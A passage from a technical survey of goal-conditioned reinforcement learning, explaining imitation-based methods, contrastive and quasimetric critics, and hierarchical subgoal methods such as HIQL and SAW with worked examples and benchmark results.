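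Ghosh and colleagues left the step count out of their main experiments because GCSL worked well without it. They acknowledge that GCSL can learn roundabout routes in theory, but report fairly direct ones on their benchmarks, which had short episodes of 50 steps. Distant goals are also rare in the training data. Of the 1,225 examples from one episode, 49 have a goal one step away and only one has a goal 49 steps away. *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning with Sub-Goal Prediction* (2023) found this imbalance in three environments.

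Imitation also has no mechanism for stitching. If one trajectory runs from cell 1 to cell 4 and another from cell 4 to cell 7, no example shows what to do in cell 1 when the goal is cell 7. A network may still choose the right action because it was trained on similar goals, but the training objective doesn't require it to. A bootstrapped critic can combine the two trajectories if it updates its estimates for all goals after every step, as Kaelbling's table did. It learns a value of 0.729 for reaching cell 7 from cell 4, then propagates that value back along the first trajectory to get 0.9⁶ = 0.531 for cell 1.

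Imitation makes a more serious error when outcomes depend on luck. A jump from the spring in cell 4 lands in cell 7 one time in ten and otherwise in a pit. If the agent has jumped 100 times, reaching cell 7 in ten of them, and has walked there five times, then imitation has ten examples of jumping to cell 7 and five of walking. The 90 failed jumps appear only as demonstrations of how to reach the pit. The policy therefore learns to jump two-thirds of the time when its goal is cell 7, although walking always works.

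After an initial random phase, the agents in the GCSL experiments always took their most probable action. Such an agent would jump every time and reach cell 7 in one attempt out of ten. Its new attempts would add lucky jumps to the training data but no walks. Further training would therefore not correct the mistake unless the agent happened to walk through cell 7 on its way to another goal. The proof by Ghosh and colleagues doesn't apply here because the spring makes the environment random.

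Bayes' rule gives the general form of the error. A policy that imitates perfectly chooses actions with probability

π(a | s, g) = P(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

P(g | s, a) measures how likely the action is to lead to the goal, but the formula multiplies it by P(a | s), which measures how often the agent has taken that action for any reason. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) relates this kind of imitation to Q-values and concludes that existing methods don't necessarily improve the policy, but that a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

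Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, kept the imitation but also trained on failures. Their network estimates each action's probability of success, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. In every trajectory, the training target is 1 for states the agent reached. The target for the goal it was pursuing is a similarity score between that goal and the state where the episode ended. A jump towards cell 7 that ends in the pit therefore lowers the estimate for jumping. A second network learns the similarity score from which states occurred close together in the agent's trajectories, so nobody has to supply a measure of distance.

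Zhang and colleagues report that their method overcame biases in the agent's initial behaviour and did at least as well as leading methods based on GCSL or hindsight replay. But the correction is coarse. Every action in a failed episode gets the same low target, with more weight on actions near the end, so a good first step can lose credit because of a later mistake. Episodes that reach the goal by a detour also still count as demonstrations.

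### A classifier for the future

Contrastive learning trains a network to tell matching pairs from random ones. Zhang and colleagues use it to score similarity, but Eysenbach and colleagues had already built a critic on it in 2020. Their method, C-learning, trains a classifier to judge whether a state comes from the future of the current state and action. In 2022, Eysenbach and colleagues presented a simpler version called contrastive RL, which trains its critic as follows:

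1. Draw a state s and an action a from the stored trajectories.
2. Draw a true future state from the same trajectory. The number of steps ahead is random, and the chance of each number shrinks by a factor γ per step. In the bell picture from the first section, this is the state in which the bell rings.
3. Draw random states by taking the future states of other, randomly chosen state-action pairs.
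4. Train the critic f(s, a, g) to give true future states high scores and random states low ones.

The function σ(f) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)) turns a score into the probability that g is a true future state. For one true state g⁺ and one random state g⁻, the loss is

−log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) − log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻))).

To see what the best possible classifier learns, fix the state, the action and one candidate state g. Among true futures, g appears with frequency p(g | s, a). Among random states, it appears with its overall frequency p(g). If the classifier sees as many true states as random ones, the best probability it can give is the share of g's appearances that are true futures:

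σ(f*) = p(g | s, a) / (p(g | s, a) + p(g)).

For any score, σ(f) / (1 − σ(f)) equals e^f. Applying this to both sides gives

f*(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)].

The numerator is the time-share value. The denominator doesn't depend on the action, so the action with the highest score is also the action most likely to lead to g.

For example, suppose cell 7 makes up 4% of all future states in the data, 6% of those that follow a move right from cell 4, and 2% of those that follow a move left. The best classifier gives the move right a probability of 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.6, which is a score of 0.41. It gives the move left a probability of one-third, which is a score of −0.69. If cell 7 were rarer overall, both scores would rise by the same amount, and the move right would still score higher.

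The classifier also corrects imitation's mistake with the spring. Dividing the imitation formula by P(a | s) gives P(g | s, a) / P(g | s), which ranks actions as the critic does. Imitation gave jumping twice the probability of walking, but the agent had jumped twenty times as often as it had walked. After dividing by each action's frequency, walking scores ten times higher than jumping, which matches the ratio of their true success rates.

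Like the value network of Schaul and colleagues, contrastive RL's critic encodes the state and goal separately and scores them by the dot product, but it also encodes the action with the state. This makes random states easy to supply, because each true future in a batch can serve as a random state for all the other pairs. A batch of 256 pairs gives 256 true examples and 65,280 random ones. The critic needs no bootstrapping and no test of whether the agent reached a goal.

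The policy learns to choose actions with high scores, then collects more data for the critic. In the online experiments, it trained on goals drawn at random from the stored states. When Eysenbach and colleagues instead drew goals only from states the agent went on to reach, performance was consistently poor, perhaps because those goals were too easy.

C-learning uses the same kind of classifier but trains it by bootstrapping. It labels the next state as a true future. For a randomly chosen goal, it estimates the chance of reaching that goal from the next state and weights a "true future" label by that estimate. This lets it evaluate a new policy using only old data. The analysis behind C-learning also predicted the best proportion of relabelled goals for Q-learning, and experiments confirmed the prediction. Andrychowicz and colleagues had looked for a good proportion by trying several.

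### Choosing the true future from a list

Many later papers train the critic with a different loss, called InfoNCE. Instead of judging states one at a time, the critic has to pick the true future state from a list that also contains random states. The loss turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and then takes the negative log of the true state's probability:

loss = −log [e^(f(s, a, g₁)) / Σ_j e^(f(s, a, g_j))],

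where g₁ is the true future state and the sum covers the whole list.

The score is often minus the distance between two encodings, f = −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖, where φ encodes the state and action and ψ encodes the goal. If the true goal is at distance 1 and two random goals are at distances 3 and 4, the exponentials of their scores are 0.368, 0.050 and 0.018. The true goal's probability is 0.368 / 0.436 = 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. If training reduces the true goal's distance to 0.5, the probability rises to 0.90 and the loss falls to 0.11.

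The minus sign is essential, but Wang and colleagues omit it in their 2025 paper on very deep networks and print the critic as the distance itself. With that formula, the true goal in the example would have a probability of only 0.035 and a loss of 3.35, and training would push it further away. The policy, which maximises the critic, would choose actions that lead away from the goal. The omission is presumably a misprint, since their agents reach their goals.

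InfoNCE has a weakness that the yes/no classifier lacks. Its probabilities depend only on how the goals on one list compare with each other, and every goal on the list has the same state and action. Distances of 2, 4 and 5 give exactly the same loss as 1, 3 and 4. The best critic is therefore

f*(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)] − log c(s, a),

where c(s, a) can be any positive function of the state and action. The policy compares different actions for the same goal, so this extra term can change its choice. In the example with the 6% and the 2%, adding 2 to every score for the move left would not change the loss, but it would raise the score for cell 7 from −0.69 to 1.31. The policy would then go left, away from the goal.

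Eysenbach and colleagues handled this by adding a penalty of 0.01 times the square of log Σ_j e^(f(s, a, g_j)) to the loss. The penalty is 0.007 for distances of 1, 3 and 4, and 0.033 for 2, 4 and 5, so the two lists no longer have the same loss. The penalty pulls c(s, a) towards the same constant for every state and action, but only approximately. The loss in the main text of Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper has no such penalty, so as written it leaves c(s, a) unconstrained.

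### The 2022 experiments

Eysenbach and colleagues compared contrastive RL with three alternatives in online training: hindsight replay with a strong actor-critic algorithm, imitation of relabelled trajectories, and a model that predicts the distribution of future states directly. The tasks included reaching, pushing and moving a block between bins with simulated robot arms, and steering a four-legged robot through a U-shaped maze. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

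When the agent received exact positions, contrastive RL did best on both pushing tasks and was the only method to solve the bin task. The predictive model did best in the maze, where the goal was a pair of coordinates. In a separate test with goals of one to seven dimensions, contrastive RL outperformed the predictive model when goals had four or more dimensions. Predicting every detail of a future state gets harder as the number of dimensions grows, while the classifier only has to recognise such a state.

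With camera images, contrastive RL succeeded in fewer than half its attempts at the bin task and the harder pushing task, but none of the alternatives made progress on either. Eysenbach and colleagues also gave hindsight replay standard aids for learning from images, such as training on altered copies of each picture. These helped on some tasks, but switching to contrastive RL helped more.

The policies could still depend on irrelevant parts of the image. One agent pushed a black object to its goal in 78% of attempts and a red one in 73%, but it failed every time when the table changed from white to yellow.

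No single version of the critic was best on every task. C-learning beat the simpler yes/no classifier on three tasks and did worse on others. A critic trained on the sum of both losses was consistently among the best, which favours combining bootstrapping with direct prediction over dropping bootstrapping.

The offline experiments used AntMaze, a set of recorded trajectories of a simulated four-legged robot in mazes of three sizes. Eysenbach and colleagues added an imitation term to the policy's objective to keep the policy close to actions in the data. They also trained several critics and used the lowest score. The table gives success rates in per cent for the version with five critics. IQL is an offline method that uses bootstrapping.

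| Maze and dataset | Goal-conditioned imitation | IQL | Contrastive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | 65.4 | 87.5 | 79.8 |
| small, diverse | 60.9 | 62.2 | 77.6 |
| medium, play | 58.1 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
| medium, diverse | 67.3 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| large, play | 32.4 | 39.6 | 48.6 |
| large, diverse | 36.9 | 47.5 | 54.1 |

Contrastive RL had the highest score on five of the six datasets. Its lead over IQL in the medium mazes was only about 1.5 points, which is similar to the variation between runs. The lead of 7 to 9 points in the large mazes is better evidence. But Eysenbach and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, and IQL didn't use relabelled goals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping bootstrapping. Goal-conditioned imitation did better here than the corridor examples might suggest. Imitation without a goal input never succeeded in the medium and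 large mazes, so much of the benefit came from giving the policy a goal.

### On a real robot

*Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (Zheng et al., 2024) adapted contrastive RL for a real robot arm. According to Eysenbach's lecture slides, *Self-Supervised Agents* (2025), the robot learned from a fixed set of imperfect recordings, without practising during training. It worked directly from camera images, with no separate system to track objects, and a user commanded it by supplying an image of the desired result. The slides compare the method with IQL and present a task that contrastive RL solved. They give no success rates, so they show that the method can work on a physical robot but not how reliably.

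The slides also report that the learned encodings interpolate between observations better than those of a variational autoencoder. This could help with planning, because a point between the encodings of the current state and the goal may correspond to a useful intermediate state.

### Whose future the critic predicts

The critic measures what happened after an action in the data, which depends on what the agent did next, often while pursuing another goal. Suppose the left door at a junction leads to the goal in three steps and the right door in six. In the data, 10% of the agents that went left carried on to the goal and the rest turned back, while 50% of those that went right carried on. If agents that arrive stay at the goal, at γ = 0.9 the left door is worth 0.1 × 0.729 = 0.073 and the right door 0.5 × 0.531 = 0.266. The policy will therefore go right, although an agent that always carried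 on to the goal would do better by going left, with 0.729 against 0.531.

Online training can correct this if the improved policy goes through the left door often enough to produce new data. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that each round of contrastive RL improves the policy, up to an error of 2γε / (1 − γ). The proof assumes a perfect critic, a finite set of states and actions, and a step that discards any trajectory whose probability differs by more than a fraction ε between the commanded goal and the goal it reached. At γ = 0.99 the error is 198ε. Since the time share can't exceed 1, the guarantee is meaningful only if ε is below about 0.005. The main experiments didn't discard trajectories, because doing so could hurt performance.

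With a fixed dataset, the procedure amounts to a single round of improvement over the behaviour in the data. Contrastive RL also takes each true future from the same trajectory as the action, so, like imitation, it isn't trained to join the route from cell 1 to cell 4 with the route from cell 4 to cell 7. C-learning can join them because it estimates what would happen if the agent kept pursuing the goal, but this requires bootstrapping. Contrastive difference predictive coding, a 2024 method that Eysenbach describes, also builds its estimate from the next state and the states likely to follow it. Since 2023, other researchers have tried to recover shortest routes by structuring the critic as a distance.

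The critic also gets very few relevant examples when horizons are long. At γ = 0.99, the setting in the 2022 experiments, a true future state lies 100 steps ahead on average, and only about one in 23,000 lies more than 1,000 steps ahead. In a task of 3,000 steps, like the longest humanoid maze in *OGBench*, training would almost never pair the starting state with the goal.

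## 2018 to 2025: splitting distant goals into nearer ones

Even when the training data include distant goals, the critic has to make a very fine distinction to use them, because a step in the wrong direction usually costs only two extra steps. If the goal is d steps away, it is d − 1 steps away after a good step and d + 1 after a bad one. The first-arrival values of those two states differ by

γ^(d−1) − γ^(d+1).

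| Steps to the goal | Gap at γ = 0.99 | Gap at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.0020 |
| 100 | 0.0074 | 0.0018 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000087 | 0.00074 |

Suppose the critic's estimates are off by about 0.001. At γ = 0.99, this hardly matters for a goal 10 steps away, because the gap is 18 times the error. At 1,000 steps, the error is more than 1,000 times the gap, and the policy's choice is effectively random. Raising γ to 0.999 helps with the distant goal but makes the near one harder. Another option is to drop the discount and give a reward of −1 for every step. The gap is then 2 at any distance, but the critic can't reliably distinguish −999 from −1,001 if its estimates are off by more than about 0.1%.

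Any route to a distant goal passes through nearer states, and choosing an action for a goal ten steps away is much easier than choosing one for a distant goal. Researchers have therefore tried to give the agent a series of subgoals.

### Searching a graph of remembered states

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, left the long-range part of the problem to an ordinary route-finding algorithm. The agent first trains a goal-conditioned policy and critic with a reward of −1 per step and no discount, so each value is minus the estimated number of steps to the goal. It then reaches distant goals as follows:

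1. It takes 1,000 observations from its past experience as the nodes of a graph.
2. The critic estimates the number of steps from each node to every other. If the estimate is below a limit, set at three steps in the experiments, the program adds an edge of that length.
3. The program adds the current state and the goal to the graph, and a standard algorithm finds the shortest path between them.
4. The policy takes an action towards the first waypoint on the path, and the program recomputes the path from the new state. Once the goal itself is close, the policy heads straight for it.

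The policy therefore only has to reach states a few steps away, even if the whole route is long. Path lengths in the graph also obey the triangle inequality, which later methods build into the critic.

Some pairs of states have no route between them, and a network can't output an infinite distance. Eysenbach and colleagues solved this by having the critic output a probability for each number of steps, with a last category for all distances beyond a maximum. Without this change, the method did worse than a random policy.

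In simple two-dimensional mazes, the method reached goals more than 100 steps away with little loss of success, while the same policy without the graph failed. A harder test used simulated houses, where the agent saw only a panoramic image of its surroundings and an image of the goal. Eysenbach and colleagues report that the method reached goals up to 20 steps away in about 90% of attempts. The success rates of hindsight replay and three other methods fell quickly as the distance grew. The best of these four, semi-parametric topological memory, also searched a graph, but it had learned its distances from a random policy, so they predicted less accurately what the trained policy could reach.

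The method also worked in houses it had not trained on, provided it had 1,000 random observations from the new house to build a graph. It reached almost 80% of goals 10 steps away and 40% of goals 20 steps away. Without the graph, its success rate was below 20% at 10 steps and close to zero at 20.

The graph's main weakness is false shortcuts. A thousand nodes make 999,000 ordered pairs, many of which never occurred in training. If the critic wrongly rates one pair in 10,000 as close, the graph contains about 100 edges between places that are far apart in the house. The search favours these edges because they make routes look shorter. The agent may spend its whole attempt trying to reach a waypoint that is supposedly two steps away but is in another room.

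To reduce such errors, Eysenbach and colleagues trained three critics separately and used the average or the largest of their distance estimates, so that one critic's underestimate was less likely to create a false shortcut. This raised success by 10 to 20% for goals at least 10 steps away. When the critics shared some of their layers, they made the same mistakes and the shortcuts came back. The limit on edge length also needs tuning. If it is too low, the search finds no route, and if it is too high, more underestimated distances enter the graph.

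The nodes also have to cover the places the agent may need to pass through. A house is easy to cover, and cutting the graph to 100 observations made no noticeable difference there. But three cubes that can each be in 100 positions have up to a million arrangements, so a robot that moves objects could need a far larger graph.

### One policy that sets goals for another

A second policy can propose subgoals, which removes the need for a graph. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, took this approach with HIRO, the system whose lower policy often matched the position in its target state and ignored the joint angles. HIRO's upper policy acts once every c steps. Its action is a desired change in the state, g, such as "three metres further along, with the legs in this position". The lower policy controls the motors and earns

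−‖s_t + g_t − s_(t+1)‖,

the negative distance between the desired state and the state it produced. Between decisions, the program updates g so that the target stays in the same place. If the robot has to move 3 metres and has covered half a metre, g becomes 2.5 metres.

Only the lower level is goal-conditioned in the sense used so far. The upper policy learns from the task's own reward, which a person still has to write, such as a reward for moving the robot closer to a target.

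Training both levels at once causes a problem that a single policy doesn't have. Early in training, the upper policy may set a goal 3 metres ahead while the lower policy, which can hardly walk, stumbles 1 metre to the left. The stored experience then pairs that goal with a move to the left. A few thousand episodes later, the lower policy can walk, so the record no longer matches what it would do when given that goal.

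Nachum and colleagues correct old records by changing their goals. For each stored stretch of c steps, the program compares ten candidate goals: the original one, the change in state that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change. It keeps the goal that would bring the current lower policy closest to repeating the recorded actions. In the example, the corrected goal would probably be 1 metre to the left. This resembles hindsight relabelling, but the goal being replaced is one that the upper policy set for the lower policy, not one set by the user.

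The experiments used a simulated four-legged robot. In one task it had to go round a block and push it out of the way, and in another it had to push a block into a chasm and cross on top of it. Averaged over ten runs, HIRO succeeded in 99% of attempts in a maze, 92% in the pushing task and 66% at the chasm. None of the three earlier methods that Nachum and colleagues tested got above 2% on any of these tasks, although they reimplemented one of them, FuN, themselves because no official code was available. A single policy without levels made almost no progress.

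Correcting old goals clearly helped HIRO only in the two tasks with blocks. In the maze, HIRO did quite well without it. In a fourth task, collecting apples and avoiding bombs, training the lower policy first and then freezing it worked better than correcting old goals. Nachum and colleagues take this as a sign that their correction is imperfect.

*Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) identifies one reason. The correction compares actions at the recorded states. But if the current lower policy's first action differs even slightly from the recorded one, the policy reaches a different next state, and the remaining comparisons use states it may never visit. The error accumulates over the c steps. The paper's method instead uses a learned model of the environment to predict where the current lower policy would go under each candidate goal.

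### Two policies from one value function

*HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) avoided most of this by training on a fixed dataset, where old records don't become wrong as the lower policy improves. It learns one value function V(s, g) and derives both policies from it.

The value function learns by bootstrapping, with a reward of −1 for every step before the goal is reached. This reward only shifts and rescales the first-arrival value. The loss weights outcomes better than the current estimate more heavily than worse ones, which moves the estimate towards the best continuation in the data. The value function can be trained on states alone, without actions.

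Both policies then learn by weighted imitation. The program takes a state s_t from a recorded trajectory, the state k steps later and a goal g:

- The upper policy learns to propose s_(t+k) as a subgoal, with weight exp(β × [V(s_(t+k), g) − V(s_t, g)]). The weight is large if those k steps brought the agent closer to the goal.
- The lower policy learns to repeat the action a_t when its goal is s_(t+k), with weight exp(β × [V(s_(t+1), s_(t+k)) − V(s_t, s_(t+k))]). The weight is large if that one step brought the agent closer to the subgoal.

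The constant β controls how strongly the policies favour progress. Predicting a whole camera image as a subgoal would be difficult, so the upper policy predicts the ten numbers that encode the subgoal inside the value network.

Two policies can do better than one, even with the same noisy value estimates, because they make easier comparisons. For a goal 1,000 steps away, with γ = 0.99 and k = 25, the upper policy compares a subgoal 25 steps nearer the goal with one 25 steps farther away. Their values differ by about 0.000022, which is small but 25 times the gap when comparing single steps. The lower policy does compare single steps, but its subgoal is only 25 steps away, so the gap is 0.016.

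Park and colleagues work out the effect for an agent on a line that can step left or right. The true value is minus the distance to the goal, and the typical error is a fraction σ of that distance. For a goal T steps away, a single policy picks the wrong direction with probability

Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With two levels, the probability is at most

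Φ(−√2 / (σ√((T/k)² + 1))) + Φ(−√2 / (σ√(k² + 1))).

The first term is the upper policy's chance of error and the second is the lower policy's. For a goal 100 steps away and errors of 10%, the single policy is wrong 44% of the time, barely better than chance. With subgoals 10 steps away, each level is wrong 8% of the time, so the total is at most 16%. The bound rises to 39% if subgoals are 2 steps away, because the upper policy's comparison is then nearly as hard as the original one. It rises by the same amount if they are 50 steps away, because the lower policy then has the hard comparison.

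The calculation assumes that errors at different states are independent, which Park and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for a smooth neural network. Neighbouring states probably have similar errors, which partly cancel when a single policy compares those states. The advantage of two levels is therefore likely to be smaller than calculated, but it still appeared in mazes that the networks had not trained on. With goals at least 50 steps away, HIQL chose the correct action 60% of the time and a single policy 47%.

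The next table compares HIQL with three alternatives. Scores for the four-legged robot in mazes are success rates in per cent. Scores for the kitchen and CALVIN are the percentage of four subtasks completed. In CALVIN, a robot arm operates a drawer, a door and two lights.

| Dataset | Imitation, one level | Imitation, two levels | IQL values, one level | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large maze, diverse | 20.2 | 63.9 | 50.7 | 88.2 |
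| ultra maze, diverse | 14.4 | 39.4 | 21.6 | 52.9 |
| kitchen, mixed | 46.7 | 46.8 | 51.3 | 67.7 |
| CALVIN | 17.3 | 3.1 | 7.8 | 43.8 |

HIQL is well ahead on all four, though its CALVIN score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 39.5. In the medium mazes, a model that predicts whole trajectories did better, scoring 93% to 100% compared with 84% to 87% for HIQL.

Splitting the policy also helped imitation a great deal in the mazes (see the two-level imitation column). Imitation uses no value function, so subgoals must help in some way besides making noisy values tolerable.

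Only the lower policy has to be trained on the agent's actions, so HIQL can learn the rest from recordings without them. When only a quarter of the trajectories had action labels, HIQL's score was unchanged in the large maze but fell from 53% to 38% in the ultra maze.

Like imitation, HIQL gives lucky outcomes too much credit. In the corridor with the spring, a jump from cell 4 lands in cell 7 one time in ten. The value function's only information is that cell 7 sometimes follows cell 4, so its estimate for cell 4 moves towards 0.9, the value of a jump that always works. Park and colleagues note that their value function is unbiased only in deterministic environments.

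### Unreachable subgoals and fixed spacing

Graph search uses only states that the agent has seen, but an upper policy can propose a state that doesn't exist. If the data contain routes to the left and right of a pillar, a network that averages them will put the subgoal inside the pillar. The lower policy then receives a goal it can't reach, unlike any it was trained on.

Newer generative models still have this problem. *HDFlow* (Gireesh, Ju and colleagues, 2026) plans furniture assembly with a diffusion model, which produces a sequence of subgoals by gradually removing noise from random numbers. A second network, trained on successful and failed attempts, steers the sequence towards plans that are likely to work. But steering can produce subgoals the robot can't achieve. Gireesh and colleagues argue that the steering error grows with the number of dimensions, so after each steering step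 they pull the plan back towards similar subgoals from successful attempts.

The spacing between subgoals also causes trouble. HIQL worked best with subgoals 25 to 50 steps ahead and did badly at 5 or fewer. Both HIQL and HDFlow take subgoals at a fixed interval in the recorded data, but if the recorded agent wandered, the state 25 steps later may be reachable in only 5. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, point out that the upper policy is then never trained on the more distant subgoals that a competent lower policy could reach in 25 steps. They list this as a limitation of their own method too.

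### Training with subgoals and acting without them

When HIQL acts, it runs both of its policies at every step. Park and colleagues found that keeping a subgoal for several steps instead made no significant difference. The two policies together therefore compute an action from the current state and the final goal, as a single policy does. A single network could in principle learn the same behaviour, and Zhou and Kao set out to train one.

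Their first attempt tested the explanation based on noisy values. They trained a single policy for the final goal, but judged each recorded action by its progress towards a subgoal from HIQL's upper policy. If clearer comparisons explained the whole difference, this policy should have matched HIQL. In a large maze with the four-legged robot, it succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 90% for HIQL and 16% for a single policy trained without subgoals. Clearer comparisons therefore accounted for about half of the difference.

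Zhou and Kao found that the training data probably explains the rest. HIQL's lower policy learns to reach states that the recorded agent reached k steps later, so the recorded action is usually a reasonable way to get there. That action is much less likely to be good for a subgoal generated by the upper policy, or for a distant goal. Training on nearby goals therefore gives a policy more good examples to imitate. This could also explain why two levels helped imitation in the mazes.

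Their final method, SAW, has three stages. It trains a value function, then a helper policy that only learns to reach states k steps ahead, and finally the single policy that the user will command. For a state s, a recorded action a, a goal g and a state w that the recorded agent reached k steps later, the single policy maximises

e^(αA(s, a, g)) log π(a | s, g) − e^(βA(s, w, g)) D_KL(π(· | s, g) ‖ π_helper(· | s, w)).

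A(s, a, g) and A(s, w, g) measure the progress towards g from taking action a and from reaching w. The first term is ordinary weighted imitation. D_KL measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ, so the second term trains the single policy to act towards g as the helper acts towards w. This training is stronger when w is a good subgoal.

Suppose the agent is in cell 4 of the corridor and its goal is cell 10. One trajectory went from cell 4 to cell 7, three steps closer to the goal, and another went from cell 4 to cell 1, three steps farther away. If progress is counted in steps and β is 0.5, the weights are e^1.5 and e^−1.5, so the single policy copies the helper's move towards cell 7 about 20 times as strongly as its move towards cell 1. SAW takes every subgoal from the data, so it doesn't need a network to generate them and can't train on impossible ones.

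Zhou and Kao tested SAW on 20 datasets from *OGBench* and took the other methods' scores from the benchmark's paper. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the hardest tasks. The method in the "one level" column uses the same kind of value function as HIQL and SAW.

| Task | One level | Contrastive RL | HIQL | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four-legged robot, giant maze | 0 | 16 | 65 | 73 |
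| humanoid, large maze | 2 | 24 | 49 | 46 |
| humanoid, giant maze | 0 | 3 | 12 | 35 |
| arm with drawer, window and buttons | 42 | 19 | 38 | 63 |
| arm with three cubes | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| four-legged robot, giant maze, camera images | 1 | 47 | 6 | 10 |

SAW matched or beat HIQL on most tasks without using subgoals when it acted. The clearest gain was in the giant humanoid maze, where routes can take 3,000 steps. HIQL's compressed subgoals seem to be part of the reason. SAW got worse in the giant mazes when Zhou and Kao trained its helper on the same compressed subgoals, but HIQL learned nothing useful there when it had to predict full states instead. SAW can use full states because it never has to predict a subgoal. A version that copied the helper's actions for generated subgoals, as a 2021 method called RIS does, performed worst of all.

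The gap between SAW and the one-level policy overstates the effect of the training method, because Zhou and Kao also gave their networks extra layers. They found that these layers alone improved results considerably in several mazes. The comparison with HIQL, which has similar layers, is fairer. SAW's 72% on one single-cube task depended on changing a setting of the value function. It scored 32% with the benchmark's usual setting.

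These results suggest that a robot doesn't need separate levels when it acts, at least if it can observe the full state. Subgoals were still essential during training. Without the helper's training on nearby goals, SAW would be weighted imitation with one level, which succeeded in at most 1% of attempts in the giant mazes.

HIQL and SAW also depend on a usable value function. In the giant maze with camera images, value function training diverged for both, and contrastive RL, which doesn't bootstrap, did far better. Training also diverged for both in every humanoid maze with camera images, where no method made real progress.

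## 2023 to 2026: learning how long it takes to get from one state to another

HIQL and SAW depend on an accurate value function, but an ordinary value network can give inconsistent estimates. It may estimate one step from a hall to a storeroom and two from the storeroom to a yard, but 50 from the hall to the yard. Since 2023, researchers have built critics that rule out this inconsistency by treating the value of a goal as a distance measured in time. Others have trained critics to predict when the agent will reach the goal, including the chance that it never does.

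### Values as distances

In a deterministic environment, the best first-arrival value for a goal d steps away is γ^d. Taking logarithms recovers the distance:

d(s, g) = log V(s, g) / log γ.

At γ = 0.9, a goal three steps away has a value of 0.729. A goal 3,000 steps away has a value of about 10^−137, but its temporal distance is 3,000, which a network can easily output.

Temporal distances obey the triangle inequality, d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c), because going through b is one way of getting from a to c. But they aren't symmetric. Suppose the door from the hall to the storeroom locks behind the agent. Getting into the storeroom takes one step, but returning takes seven, two to go out to the yard and five to walk round the building to the hall.

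| From | To the hall | To the storeroom | To the yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| hall | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| storeroom | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| yard | 5 | 6 | 0 |

A distance of this kind, which obeys the triangle inequality but may differ between the two directions, is called a quasimetric. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, prove that the lowest total penalty for getting from one state to another is always a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric gives the lowest penalties in some environment. With a single fixed goal, the values have no such structure and can be any function of the state.

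The triangle inequality applies only to the travel times of the best possible behaviour. An agent's travel times break it if, for example, the agent goes straight from the hall to the storeroom and straight from the storeroom to the yard, but wanders for 50 steps when told to go from the hall to the yard.

### Quasimetric RL

The method that Wang and colleagues built on this result, Quasimetric RL, uses a network whose output is always a quasimetric. Training maximises the average of d(s, g) over random pairs of states, subject to

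d(s, s′) ≤ the cost of the step, for every recorded step from s to s′.

The analogy is two objects joined by several chains. If someone pulls the objects apart, the shortest chain goes taut first and stops them, so the distance between them equals the length of that chain.

Suppose three recordings each contain a single move, one from the hall to the storeroom, one from the storeroom to the yard and one from the yard to the hall, with lengths 1, 2 and 5 respectively. The constraints cap the distance for each move at its length. No recording goes from the hall to the yard, but the triangle inequality limits that distance to 1 + 2 = 3, and training pushes it up to exactly 3. In the same way, the distance from the storeroom back to the hall becomes 2 + 5 = 7. A symmetric distance would fail here, because the cap of 1 from the hall to the storeroom would also apply to the way back.

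Quasimetric RL therefore joins recordings without bootstrapping. It recovers the true distances if it has enough data from a deterministic environment and a flexible enough network. Wang and colleagues also prove that if the network's distance for each step is allowed to slightly exceed that step's cost, distances between far-apart states are still nearly right, up to a known scale factor.

They compared the learned distances with the true ones in a small problem where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The data came from a random policy. The next table gives scores, where 100 is optimal, for reaching nine goals.

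| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Q-learning with hindsight goals | 22 |
| contrastive RL | 54 |
| contrastive RL with a quasimetric network | 72 |
| Quasimetric RL's objective with a symmetric distance | 73 |
| Q-learning with a quasimetric network | 86 |
| Quasimetric RL | 86 |

Most of the gain seems to come from the structure of the network, since Q-learning did equally well with a quasimetric network. But on simulated robot arms with continuous actions, Q-learning with a quasimetric network was among the worst methods. Wang and colleagues argue that such algorithms have to estimate the values of imperfect policies during training, which may not be quasimetrics. Contrastive RL needed 4.9 times as much experience as quasimetric RL to learn to push an object, and 2.7 times as much to learn to slide one.

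A single lucky step can make the method underestimate a distance. In the corridor with the spring, where only one jump in ten reaches cell 7, one recorded success caps the learned distance from cell 4 to cell 7 at 1, although the only reliable route takes three steps. Every route through cell 4 to cell 7 can then appear as much as two steps shorter than it is. Wang and colleagues derive the method for deterministic environments, though it also worked with camera images, which hide part of the state and so make outcomes look random.

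### Distances that allow for luck

Plain step counts work badly when arrival is uncertain. If the agent may fall into the pit and never arrive, the average number of steps is infinite. Averaging only the successful attempts makes the jump look like a reliable one-step route.

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, define the distance through probabilities instead:

d(s, g) = log [p(g | g) / p(g | s)].

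Here p(g | s) is the share of time an agent spends at g after starting in s, under whichever policy makes the distance smallest. A perfect contrastive critic gives goal g a score of log [p(g | s) / p(g)], so the distance is the score for starting at g minus the score for starting in s. The subtraction cancels p(g) and makes the distance from any state to itself zero.

The time share from s equals E[γ^T] multiplied by the time share of an agent that has just arrived, so the ratio above is 1 / E[γ^T] and the distance is

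d(s, g) = −log E[γ^T].

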